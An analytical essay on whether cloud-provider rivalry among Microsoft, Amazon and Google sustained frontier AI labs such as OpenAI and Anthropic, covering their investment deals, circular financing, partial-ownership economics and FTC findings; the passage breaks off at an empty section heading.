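# Did rivalry between Microsoft, Amazon and Google keep several frontier AI labs alive?

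## The claim and the deals it rests on

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are frontier labs, meaning developers whose best AI models are at or near the most capable in existence. Both rent computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These three are hyperscalers, very large cloud companies that own data centres and rent out the use of the computers in them. Since 2019 they have also invested in the two labs, publicly promising about $140 billion in total. A lab's cloud backer is a hyperscaler that has invested in it and also sells it computing power. All three hyperscalers also build AI models that compete with those of the labs they fund.

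One explanation for this arrangement is that the hyperscalers were competing for cloud customers, and that without this competition there would be only one or two frontier labs. Others think that the labs lost their independence through these deals, or that the money would have come from somewhere else anyway.

### What a lab buys from a cloud company

A lab trains a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. OpenAI (2023) said it had built several supercomputers with Microsoft on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and trained all of its models on them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said training GPT-4, then the company's best model, cost "more than $100 million", according to Colvin and Robison (2023) in *Amazon’s big bet on Anthropic looks even more important*.

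Running a finished model to answer users is called serving. Each answer uses computing, so the cost grows with the number of users. In April 2026 Anthropic was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Trainium is a custom chip, an AI processor that a cloud company designs itself instead of buying from Nvidia, the dominant supplier. Anthropic still didn't have enough chips, and it admitted that growth in consumer use had made its service less reliable at peak hours.

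The cloud companies also bring the labs customers. Each runs a model marketplace, such as Amazon's Bedrock, where businesses buy access to several developers' models through their existing cloud account. The cloud company keeps a fee on each sale. According to the final prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing, such marketplaces brought in 11% of its sales in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026 (as reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

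A young company cannot pay for all this out of sales. In 2019 OpenAI had no significant product. Its co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI (2019) that building one was the obvious way to cover computing costs but would change the lab's focus, so OpenAI would license some of its technology to Microsoft instead. Anthropic introduced Claude in March 2023. By October it had reportedly signed a multiyear Google cloud contract worth more than $3 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $87 million in January 2024, according to InterCapital.

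A lab's bills grow as it succeeds, because labs order capacity well before they use it. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year at that pace, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It owes $70.7 billion over the following twelve months under contracts that are nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Revenue had grown 45% in three months, so it may well overtake that bill, a prospect that did not exist in 2023.

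### Three claims in one

The idea that cloud rivalry kept several frontier labs alive combines three statements, and each needs its own evidence.

- Motive: Microsoft, Amazon and Google paid because they feared losing cloud business to one another.
- Need: OpenAI and Anthropic could not have stayed at the frontier without this money.
- Number: more frontier labs therefore exist than otherwise would.

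Rivalry could have motivated an investment that the lab would have survived without. If Amazon invested in Anthropic out of fear of Microsoft, but a pension fund would have invested the same amount, then rivalry changed who owns Anthropic and not much else. A lab might also have depended entirely on a cloud company that would have invested even without a rival, to fill its data centres or just to make a return.

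How much a lab needs these deals varies with the year. Evidence about a lab with tens of billions of dollars in annual sales in 2026 is little help in judging what a lab with no product needed in 2019.

Whether the deals increased the number of frontier labs is the hardest part of the claim to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Google develops its own frontier models, and Microsoft or Amazon might have reached the frontier too if they had put the same billions into their own models. Other start-ups also couldn't rent the chips that went to OpenAI and Anthropic. If the deals saved those two labs but displaced other frontier developers, the net gain was less than two.

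### The deals, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft made the first of these deals when it invested in OpenAI in 2019. The deal included exclusivity, a term that obliges a lab to use, or sell through, only one cloud. OpenAI had previously worked with Google's cloud too, as GeekWire pointed out, so the deal shut out a rival. Microsoft invested again in 2021, and invested much more in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. Neither company disclosed the 2023 sum, but Quartz cited a report by the news site Semafor that it was $10 billion.

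Anthropic's early dealings look more like an auction. Google bought about 10% of the company for $300 million in late 2022, according to Data Center Dynamics, and became its "preferred" cloud provider. Meyer (2023), in *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic’s new AI BFF*, noted that Amazon became its "primary" one about nine months later. Amazon offered up to $4 billion, and also got a showcase for its custom chips and a supply of future Claude models for Bedrock. Within five weeks, Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. Reuters' *Google agrees to invest up to $2 billion in OpenAI rival Anthropic* (2023) attributed this to Google's wish to compete better with Microsoft. Amazon doubled its investment in November 2024.

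Until November 2025, Microsoft had backed OpenAI, while Amazon and Google had backed Anthropic. That month Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure services (Bowden, *Microsoft and NVIDIA to Invest in Anthropic*, 2025). Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) reports that Microsoft and OpenAI had already revised their contract, which made room for such deals. Three months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it, far more than Amazon had put into Anthropic. In April 2026 Amazon and Google both promised to invest more in Anthropic, with Google committing up to $40 billion (Bloomberg, *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic*, 2026).

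| Date | Investor and lab | Promised | First payment, where known | What the lab promised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft, OpenAI | $1bn | – | Azure as exclusive cloud; Microsoft as preferred partner for selling its technology | OpenAI |
| Late 2022 | Google, Anthropic | $300m | $300m | Google as preferred cloud | Data Center Dynamics; Meyer |
| January 2023 | Microsoft, OpenAI | "Multi-billion"; reportedly $10bn | – | Azure as exclusive cloud for research, products and developer access | OpenAI; Quartz |
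| September 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic | Up to $4bn | $1.25bn | Amazon as primary cloud; training on Amazon's chips; future models on Bedrock | Amazon; Colvin and Robison |
| October 2023 | Google, Anthropic | Up to $2bn | $500m | No new promise reported; earlier cloud contract of over $3bn | Reuters; Music Business Worldwide |
| November 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic | $4bn | – | Amazon as primary training partner | Amazon |
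| November 2025 | Microsoft, Anthropic | Up to $5bn | – | $30bn of Azure services | Bowden |
| February 2026 | Amazon, OpenAI | $50bn | $15bn | $100bn over eight years on top of an existing $38bn contract; large-scale use of Trainium | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Amazon, Anthropic | Up to $25bn | $5bn | Over $100bn of Amazon cloud spending in ten years | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Google, Anthropic | Up to $40bn | $10bn | At least $121.3bn of spending with Google by July 2033 | Bloomberg; Lichtenberg |
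| November 2026 | Google, Anthropic | About $10bn, out of the April promise | About $10bn | None reported; Google bought shares at the listing price | Zinner |

The $121.3 billion comes from Anthropic's prospectus and may cover more than one contract, so it is not necessarily the price of Google's investment.

The overlapping deals are equally consistent with hedging and with a rivalry in which each cloud company has to offer any model its competitors sell. They are harder to reconcile with a simple story in which each hyperscaler backs one lab against the others. Quartz reported in November 2023 that industry experts saw the deals as hedging, and noted that Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had also invested in Inflection AI, which made a competing chatbot.

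### Promised money and paid money

The labs have received much less than the announced sums. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $33 billion over three rounds. It also reports that Amazon had paid in about $18 billion by October 2026, a figure it took from Amazon's quarterly filing. The remaining $15 billion matches the undrawn balance that AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists from Amazon's July filing. Amazon made the last $20 billion conditional on "certain commercial milestones".

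Google had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic before the listing, by Lichtenberg's figures. It paid $10 billion of its April 2026 commitment at once, and Zinner's account of the agreement implies that it paid another $10 billion before November. That leaves only about $3 billion from before April 2026. Amazon had paid $8 billion by then. So only about $11 billion of the roughly $51 billion that these two original cloud backers have now paid bears on whether Anthropic needed them while it was small.

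Google's purchase at the listing can easily be counted twice. It gave Anthropic about $10 billion in cash but reduced what Anthropic could still draw under the April agreement from $20 billion to $10 billion. Microsoft also bought shares in that private sale. According to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI*, $35 billion of Amazon's commitment depends on conditions that OpenAI must meet by the end of 2028. Some investment may also not be in cash. When Google made its 2023 promise, Data Center Dynamics could not establish whether part of it would be credits for Google's own cloud.

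Much larger sums are due to flow the other way through committed spend, a lab's contractual promise to buy a minimum amount of cloud services, often whether or not it uses them. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, in both cases "regardless of actual usage". Together, these commitments are about four and a half times what the two companies have paid in. People call it circular financing when an investor's money returns to it as payment for its own products, and Axios reported unease about the arrangement when Microsoft and Nvidia joined in. But most of the money Anthropic has promised to spend has to come from customers or other investors, because Amazon and Google haven't given it that much.

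In return for their investments, Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic and Google holds 13.4%. Both hold non-voting shares, which give them a claim on the company's value but no vote in its decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an earlier draft of the prospectus, describes the holders of this class of stock as mainly "strategic business partners".

### Who holds which view

The companies have presented the deals as a way for labs to stay independent. Microsoft (2023) stressed that its agreement left each side free to sell the resulting technology on its own, and OpenAI wrote that the money would let it continue its "independent research". Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, also studied the partnerships. According to their summary, one company that answered the regulator's questions believed that only a few developers could advance beyond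 the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud companies were an important way for those developers to keep ahead. This supports the claim that labs needed the deals, but gives less support to the claim that the deals kept more labs alive, because the company assumed the field would stay small.

Critics see the labs as dependent on Big Tech. Lina Khan, who opened the study as the commission's chair in January 2024, warned at the time that investments by dominant companies might distort innovation and undermine fair competition. In November 2026 she said that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Colvin and Robison that the start-ups and Big Tech had become "all the same". The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing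 Web* (2026) takes circular financing as its starting point. The panel included Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group. Anthropic concedes part of the point in its prospectus, warning that its cloud partners are also its competitors and may put their own computing needs first.

These critics can accept that the labs needed the money. If a lab would have failed without its backer, that dependence gives the backer influence over it. The critics and the companies disagree about whether such a lab should count as a separate competitor.

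The view that capital was plentiful anyway draws on later funding rounds, which don't show that such money was available in 2023. Financial investors led Anthropic's rounds of $13 billion in September 2025 and $30 billion in February 2026, according to Sacra. SoftBank and Nvidia supplied $60 billion of the $110 billion that OpenAI raised in February 2026, according to ABI Research. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, Mowshowitz calculated. In November 2023, Ivana Delevska of the investment firm Spear Invest told Quartz that funding for start-ups was tighter than before, and that she expected more of them to turn to cash-rich technology companies as a result.

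Even in 2026, money may have been the wrong measure of what Amazon and Google provided to Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to Amazon that April at a valuation of $350 billion, although other investors had offered to buy at more than $800 billion. Google got the same price days later. A company short only of cash would have taken the better offer. Perhaps Anthropic accepted a lower price to get chips and data centres that financial investors could not supply, though a price agreed earlier would explain the discount just as well. Anthropic could also get computing power from outside the hyperscalers. SiliconANGLE reported that it had agreed to pay SpaceX, which develops competing models, $1.25 billion a month to use its supercomputers.

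## Economic theory: why a cloud company would fund a lab

A pension fund that buys shares in a lab gains only if the shares rise in value or pay dividends. A cloud company can also sell the lab computing power and resell its models, and it may lose customers if another cloud signs the lab first. Some of these reasons to invest exist only because cloud companies compete. To identify them, we can imagine a monopolist that owns the world's only cloud. If the monopolist would make the same investment, rivalry isn't needed to explain it. The real market is between monopoly and full competition. Microsoft, Amazon and Google hold 65% of it worldwide, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026).

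### Five reasons to fund a lab

A lab is a very large cloud customer. Computing and staff are its biggest costs, as Carpinelli and colleagues note. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the more than $2 trillion in undelivered orders at Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. A cloud company pays for buildings and chips before the first customer arrives, so most of the rent from an otherwise idle machine is profit.

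The monopolist would also want the lab as a customer, but it would not have to pay to win it, because the lab could not rent computing from anyone else. It would invest only in a lab that could not operate without the money, and only if the lab's later payments for computing covered the investment. A cloud company with rivals may also pay a lab that would have bought computing anyway, to win the contract over another cloud company.

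The lab's model can also bring in other customers. *Big Tech’s playbook for AI investment*, by the venture capital firm Wing, explains that cloud companies partnered with labs partly to offer customers models that set them apart from other clouds. The direct income from this is limited. SemiAnalysis' *Anthropic growth and Bedrock mix* distinguishes a cloud that owns the model it sells from one that only distributes it. When Amazon sells access to Claude, Anthropic is the seller of record. The customer's other spending on Amazon's cloud may be worth more than the fee Amazon earns on Claude. Jared Grogan's *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a business can switch models in an afternoon, while moving its stored data to another cloud is slow and expensive. A customer that chose Amazon's cloud for Claude may therefore stay because its data is hard to move.

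A cloud monopolist would have no rival clouds to take customers from, but it would still compete with companies' own machines. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated that in 2023 roughly 60% of data centres still belonged to the companies that used the hardware in them. A good model might persuade some of those companies to move to the cloud, so even a monopolist would have a reason to fund a lab, though rivalry would make that reason stronger.

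A cloud company that designs its own chips has another reason to fund a lab. Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company makes a thousand or a million, so it needs a customer that will use a large number of them. A lab's engineers can also find faults in the chips and write missing software. Under the April 2026 agreement, Anthropic expected nearly a gigawatt of Amazon's Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips to come online by the end of the year. The blog IP Carrier (2026) argued that Amazon wanted more than cheap chips and was combining chip design, training, cloud delivery and business sales into a single system. The main rival in chips is Nvidia, not another cloud company. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main parts of the AI hardware industry as oligopolies with high profit margins. A cloud company with no cloud rivals would still pay those margins, so it would have the same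 reason to want a first user for its own chips.

A stake in a lab also insures a cloud company against the failure of its own models. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, counted about 132 investments by Microsoft and its venture capital arm in generative AI companies, including Mistral AI, another model developer, between July 2019 and December 2025. A cloud monopolist would buy less of this insurance because, if its models failed, it would lose the profit on them but the successful labs would still have to rent its computers. A cloud company with rivals could lose its computing customers as well.

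The fear of being shut out is the only motive that requires rivalry. If Microsoft signs an exclusive deal with the best lab, Amazon cannot offer that lab's models. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the cloud companies' spending on AI as partly defensive, because a company that holds back may lose business customers and partnerships with labs. The paper also warns that defensive spending can earn a poor return.

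A cloud company has less to fear from losing a lab when other labs have similar models. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI model and also competes with the businesses that buy it. The company can gain by giving those businesses worse service, but it has less incentive to do so when they can easily switch suppliers. Cloud companies are in a similar position to those buyers. Losing one lab matters little to Amazon if two others have models that are nearly as good and will sell through it. The fear therefore fades as the number of good labs rises. It could explain why a cloud company funded a second or third lab, but is unlikely to explain funding a tenth.

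A monopolist might also fund a second lab because competing labs charge less for their models, so people use the models more and the cloud sells more computing. A single dominant lab could also push hard for a lower price on that computing. A world with one cloud could therefore still have more than one lab, although the monopolist would not have to hurry to fund another and could choose how much competition it wanted.

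### What a stake costs when the money comes back

Suppose a cloud company and a lab agree to a circular financing deal, in which the company invests $4 billion in the lab and the lab promises to spend $4 billion on the company's computing. If providing that computing costs the company half of what it charges, the company pays $4 billion for the shares and $2 billion to run the machines, and gets $4 billion back from the lab. It ends up with $4 billion worth of shares for about $2 billion.

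The company gets the shares for less than $4 billion only if the machines would otherwise have stood idle. If chips are scarce, other customers would have paid full price for the same machines, and the company would have made a $2 billion profit without buying any shares. Under the deal, it spends a net $2 billion instead of earning $2 billion, so the shares cost it the full $4 billion.

| $ billion | Idle chips, no deal | Idle chips, deal | Scarce chips, no deal | Scarce chips, deal |
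|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for shares | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Sales to the lab | 0 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Sales to other customers | 0 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| Cost of serving customers | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Net cash | 0 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Real cost of the shares | – | 2 | – | 4 |

Most cases fall between these two. Let *I* be the investment, *R* the spending the lab promises, *m* the profit margin on computing and *s* the share of that computing that the cloud company would have sold anyway. Then the real cost of the shares is

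*I* − *m* × (1 − *s*) × *R*.

If the margin is one half and the cloud company would have sold half of the computing anyway, the shares cost it $3 billion. The fraction sold anyway, *s*, also includes whatever the lab would have bought from the company without the investment. If the lab would have signed the same contract regardless, there is no discount on the shares, even when the cloud company has idle machines.

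The spending counted in *R* does not have to be the investor's own money coming back. A dollar counts the same if it comes from the lab's users. Anthropic has promised to spend several times as much with Amazon and Google as the two have invested in it. If the lab in the example promised $18 billion, all of it new business, the cloud company would make a $9 billion profit on the computing, more than enough to buy the $4 billion of shares. That would be a very good deal for the cloud company, mostly because the lab had become a huge customer.

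The stake costs more once timing is taken into account, because the cloud company pays at once while the lab spends over years. In 2026 lenders charged 8.5% on the part of a loan for Anthropic's computing that no supplier had guaranteed, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). At that rate, $2 billion of profit spread evenly over ten years is worth about $1.3 billion today. The stake in the first example then costs $2.7 billion.

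The cost of serving the lab also depends on how long the chips last. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* calculates a year's cost as the price of the equipment divided by its useful life, plus running costs and a return on the capital. Suppose the lab spends its $4 billion in one year, using equipment that cost $6 billion, and everything else costs $1 billion. If the equipment lasts six years, the service costs the cloud company $2 billion, half of what the lab pays. A three-year life raises that to $3 billion, which is then also what the cloud company's shares in the lab effectively cost it. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), suggests that common financial assumptions may overstate how sustainable the industry is by a factor of two, though its author invited corrections.

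Chips were scarce for much of the period of the large deals. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, reported that cloud servers were already running short. Pilz and Heim thought data centre capacity was unlikely to grow by more than 40% a year even if demand exploded, because power, sites and parts would limit construction. In 2026 Carpinelli and colleagues still found that data centres were heavily used, and Anthropic couldn't get enough chips. So the discount was probably small in most of these years. Microsoft's 2019 investment came before the rush that followed ChatGPT and fits the idle-chip case better.

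Scarcity matters less over a longer period, because a ten-year promise lets a cloud company build a data centre that it would not otherwise have built. The new data centre doesn't take machines away from other users unless the chips or power for it are also scarce. Still, a company that invests during a shortage could have sold the computing anyway, so it must want the shares themselves or one of the strategic benefits. The monopolist would make the same calculation, so the circular flow of money is not evidence of rivalry.

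### Owning part of a competitor

*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) gives a framework for analyzing companies that own part of a competitor, as the hyperscalers do. Its central distinction is between a financial interest, which is a claim on another company's profits, and control over what that company does.

Suppose a business pays a cloud company $200 a year to use the company's own model, and the computing costs the company $50, leaving it a profit of $150. The business then switches to a lab's model at the same price. The lab spends $100 on computing and keeps $100 as profit. If the cloud company owns 15% of the lab, its share of that profit is $15. Losing the customer therefore costs it $135 instead of $150, so it has slightly less reason to cut its price or improve its model to keep that customer.

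The effect shrinks further because not every departing customer goes to that lab. If one in three does, the company recovers an average of $5 for each $150 it loses, or about 3%.

Selling computing to the lab matters more than owning part of it. If the lab rents its computing from the same cloud company, the company also makes $50 on the $100 the lab spends. Losing the customer now costs the company only $85, and most of that reduction comes from the computing. A cloud company that owned no shares in the lab would still earn the $50. Selling the shares would therefore remove only a small part of the problem, as would banning investment while allowing the supply contract.

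The result changes if the cloud company controls the lab. Salop and O'Brien showed that a company which controls a competitor but owns only part of it can do more harm than a full merger. Suppose the cloud company, with a 15% stake, could order the lab to turn the customer away, and the customer came back to the company's own model. The company would gain $150 and lose $65, made up of its $15 share of the lab's profit and the $50 it earns on computing. The lab's other shareholders would lose the remaining $85 of its profit. A company that owned the whole lab would lose $150, as much as it gained, so it would have no reason to turn the customer away.

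The same problem arises when a cloud company uses a lab against other clouds. *Partial vertical integration* (2016) shows how the remaining shareholders can end up subsidising this kind of tie-up between a supplier and a customer. If the lab gave up $100 of profit by refusing to sell through a rival cloud, a cloud company that owned 15% of the lab would bear $15 of the loss and the other shareholders $85. Kirkwood, an antitrust scholar writing for ProMarket, gives the example of Amazon persuading Anthropic to withhold its best product from a new competitor in cloud computing.

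Amazon and Google have no votes in Anthropic, so formally they have only a financial interest. But Hunold and Schluetter extend the theory to suppliers and their customers, and include influence without formal control. In their model, a company under a shareholder's influence behaves as if it had a financial interest in that shareholder. A lab that needs next year's chips from Amazon may therefore avoid hurting Amazon without being told to.

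There is little direct evidence that any of this happens. *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (O'Brien and Waehrer, 2018) reviews research on funds that own small parts of many competing companies, and concludes that the harm to competition is not well established. Unlike Amazon, which competes with Anthropic, those funds don't compete with the companies they partly own, so the finding applies only loosely here. Kirkwood lists six ways in which alliances between cloud companies and labs could reduce competition. For example, Microsoft might cut back its own research to avoid competing with OpenAI. But he knew of no case in which an alliance had eliminated a competing product. *The Dilemma of AI Alliances* (Max Planck Institute, 2025) reports that Josef Drexl and Daria Kim of the institute also worry that the alliances may discourage innovation.

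Barnett argues the opposite, that the money created the competitor. Model developers are good at research, cloud companies have capital and data centres, and the partnerships let each do what it does best. Venture capital funds may not have been willing to make such large, risky bets on a lab without revenue, so funding from a cloud company or another large platform "may have been a predicate condition" for OpenAI to enter the market. He adds that the partnership may have helped OpenAI overtake Google, whose researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

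If Barnett is right about the need for money, the loss from partial ownership seems much smaller than the gain. Customers are better off having an extra lab, even if a cloud company competes 3% less hard as a result. If the lab would have found the money anyway, the deal's main effect is to weaken competition. Barnett says critics bear the burden of showing how an independent lab could have entered at a similar pace by some other route. That is a reasonable standard for a regulator who wants to block a deal, but it doesn't show that OpenAI needed Microsoft. The division of labour he describes would also work just as well with only one cloud company.

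The market shares he reports can support either side. In December 2025, ChatGPT had about 75% of the US chatbot market, Microsoft's Copilot had 9.4% and Google's Gemini had almost 6%. Microsoft had clearly funded a competitor that beat it, but we would expect the same figures if Microsoft had competed less hard because it owned part of OpenAI.

### Vertical integration and the tendency towards monopoly

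Vipra and Korinek concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. Training a model costs the same however many people use it. If training costs $1 billion and 100 million people use the model, each has to cover $10. If two labs each spend $1 billion and split the users evenly, each user has to cover $20. Vipra and Korinek also pointed to scarce talent, data and chips, and to the advantages of being first. They expected a few leaders at the frontier and intense competition behind it.

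In such a market, an ordinary investor has good reason not to fund a second lab. Suppose everyone expects the lab's investors to lose $1 billion. A pension fund would decline, but a cloud company would still invest if it expected to lose $1.5 billion of other business without a strong model to sell. Theory comes closest here to supporting the claim that rivalry added labs, because the cloud company funds a lab that nobody would fund for its profits alone.

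Vipra and Korinek saw the ties between clouds and labs mainly as a barrier to newcomers. They described two kinds of vertical integration, the joining of successive stages of production. Google developed its own models and trained them on its own chips. Microsoft and OpenAI remained separate companies but signed an exclusive contract. Such a contract protects a lab during a shortage by reserving chips for it, but newcomers cannot rent those chips.

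They therefore wanted regulators to watch exclusive contracts closely, and said that, as a last resort, governments could bar investors in frontier labs from also investing in computing. That rule would have prevented the competition it was meant to protect if cloud money paid for the second lab. But if the labs could have raised the money elsewhere, it would have done little harm and left more chips for newcomers. They also acknowledged that concentration might make AI safer, since companies under less competitive pressure may cut fewer corners, though a rich monopolist could also build more powerful models sooner.

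The market has so far stayed concentrated without becoming a monopoly. Vipra and Korinek named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the leaders in 2023. Their 2025 paper, *Concentrating intelligence*, describes "fierce competition among the leading players" and treats greater concentration as a future possibility. *The Inference Bottleneck* counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three major providers to businesses in April 2026.

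Funding from cloud companies may have prevented a monopoly. Alternatively, the cost of serving users may have turned out to matter more than Vipra and Korinek expected. They treated it as low compared with the cost of training, but a large lab has less of an advantage when most of its costs grow with its sales. Anthropic's shortage of chips for serving Claude suggests that the cost of serving users has become substantial. If so, the frontier could support several labs even without rivalry between the cloud companies.

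### Did circular financing inflate the labs' valuations?

Grogan argues that the labs' high valuations came largely from circular financing. In his account, a cloud company invests at a price it sets itself, then earns the money back by selling computing to the lab. The next investors take that price as their starting point. An ordinary investor would press the lab to spend less on computing, but an investor who sells the computing has no reason to. High spending then helps justify a higher valuation in the next round.

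The arithmetic of the circular deal partly supports this. A cloud company that really pays $2 billion for $4 billion of shares could pay up to twice an ordinary investor's price and still break even. But when chips are scarce, it gets no discount and has no reason to overpay. If Grogan is right, cloud companies should pay more than other investors, especially when they have idle machines.

Anthropic's valuations mostly do not fit Grogan's account. He gives a valuation of $4.1 billion in April 2022, but Google's purchase later that year implies roughly $3 billion. Amazon's first investment, in 2023, may fit better, since he puts the valuation after it at $15 billion. Financial investors led the rounds with the steepest rises, to $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. The discount Amazon and Google got in April 2026 also counts against his account, unless an earlier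 agreement had fixed the price.

Anthropic's sales also grew too fast for circular financing alone to explain the valuations. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its February valuation was about 42 times the end-of-2025 figure but only 8 times the May figure.

Lenders offer another test, because they earn interest and gain nothing from a higher share price. Investors committed $34.5 billion in debt to buy Google's TPU chips for Anthropic to lease. Epoch AI notes that much of the financing for Anthropic's wider construction programme was arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped. Broadcom, which helps to make the chips, guaranteed part of any losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of that debt and 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which had no such guarantee. The guarantee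 explains only part of the gap, because the guaranteed lenders also get repaid first. Google gave similar support for data centres that developers were building with about $15.2 billion in loans.

Outsiders lent to Anthropic at their own risk, but only 13% of the chip money came on those terms. Suppliers with an interest in selling more chips backed the rest. This supports a weaker version of Grogan's argument, that suppliers make it cheaper for a lab to expand, but not his stronger claim that they invented the lab's value.

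Grogan's claim that the labs' spending was unnecessary rests heavily on DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that reported in January 2025 that it had trained a strong reasoning model for less than $6 million. He compares this with the billions that American labs expected to spend. Barnett cites industry analysts who estimated DeepSeek's full development and infrastructure costs at about $500 million, which is still cheap by comparison but far more than a small start-up could afford.

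Totals of $800 billion or more for circular financing also combine signed contracts with other kinds of commitment. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) sorts these commitments by legal status. Nvidia's $100 billion commitment to OpenAI was only a letter of intent, and it had stalled by February 2026. OpenAI's $300 billion agreement with Oracle was a reported contract with undisclosed terms. But the paper also finds that the financing depends on confidence, so if demand disappoints, investors pull back and labs lose capacity just as competition gets harder.

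A crash might not make room for new labs either. After the telecoms bust of 2001, newcomers could buy long-lived cables cheaply. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) point out in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* that AI chips wear out or become outdated much sooner, so a crash would leave less worth buying. They think the market could keep the structure it acquired during the investment boom, even if the investment made no economic sense.

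### Predictions that separate rivalry from ordinary investment

Cloud companies take part in over a hundred times more start-up deals than Apple, Meta, Tesla and Nvidia, according to Tech Policy Press' *Big Cloud is building power via pervasive investments*. Those four are rich too, which suggests that owning a cloud gives a company a reason to invest beyond having the cash. But only a few of the deals were large enough to support a frontier lab, so the total number is weak evidence about them. Identifying rivalry also requires more specific predictions, because a monopolist looking for future customers would invest in the same way.

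**Clouds without a leading model fund the runner-up.** Once Microsoft had signed OpenAI, a cloud company afraid of being shut out should have turned to the best lab still available. A financial investor would have no particular reason to prefer the runner-up, but might still choose it if the leader had no shares to sell or had become too expensive. So if rivalry drove Amazon's investment in Anthropic, Amazon should have wanted the lab more than financial investors did at the same time.

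**A cloud company with its own leading model has less reason to invest.** Google needed insurance less as its Gemini models improved, yet it promised Anthropic far more in 2026 than in 2022. That counts against both insurance and fear of being shut out as explanations for its later investments. Google may instead have wanted a large customer for its cloud and its TPU chips, which would also explain why it guaranteed payments on data centres that would house those chips. If so, its investments should come with large chip orders.

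**Deals should follow a rival's deal.** Ordinary investors respond to a lab's progress and price, while a cloud company worried about competition also responds to its rivals' recent deals. Fortune's *A.I. startups like OpenAI and Anthropic must partner with tech giants* (2023) reported Google's first investment in Anthropic in February 2023, shortly after Microsoft's large January investment in OpenAI. But Google had reportedly bought the stake in late 2022, so it could not have been responding to Microsoft's January deal. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also made every kind of investor more interested in AI, so deals would have clustered afterwards even without rivalry. The timing would point to rivalry only if cloud companies responded to each other's deals more quickly than financial investors did.

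**Cloud companies ask for terms that hurt their rivals.** A financial investor wants votes, a board seat or protection if the share price falls. A cloud company that fears its rivals will also pay for exclusivity, early access to new models or a right to match other offers. A cloud company with a monopoly would pay nothing for exclusivity, because the lab would have no other provider to choose.

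## Internal documents: what the companies said they wanted

Internal emails and board papers are better evidence of a company's motives than press releases, because their writers were trying to persuade colleagues and mostly didn't expect outsiders to read them. Those now public come from a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study and two lawsuits. Microsoft is the only cloud company whose reasons appear in them under its own name.

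### The FTC's study of three partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over contracts and internal papers. Companies must answer such orders even when the agency is not pursuing a case against them. The FTC asked for every strategic reason the companies had discussed for the partnerships, and for any analysis of the effect on competition that senior managers had received. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using company documents up to September 2024.

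The FTC staff declined to judge whether the partnerships helped or harmed competition, which would have required evidence from other companies. They had to protect trade secrets, so they blacked out names and often whole sentences, and attributed most statements only to "one CSP" (cloud service provider). Readers outside the FTC can't tell whether the reasons below came from all three cloud companies or mostly from one.

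Besides shares, the cloud companies received part of the labs' revenue, and at least one had a right to advance notice of important decisions. One contract effectively stopped a lab from releasing a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. The labs got computing at discounts larger than some that the clouds advertise, though the staff didn't know what other big customers pay after private negotiation. In at least one partnership, employees of one company worked inside the other. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company also planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models.

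### Reasons the cloud companies gave

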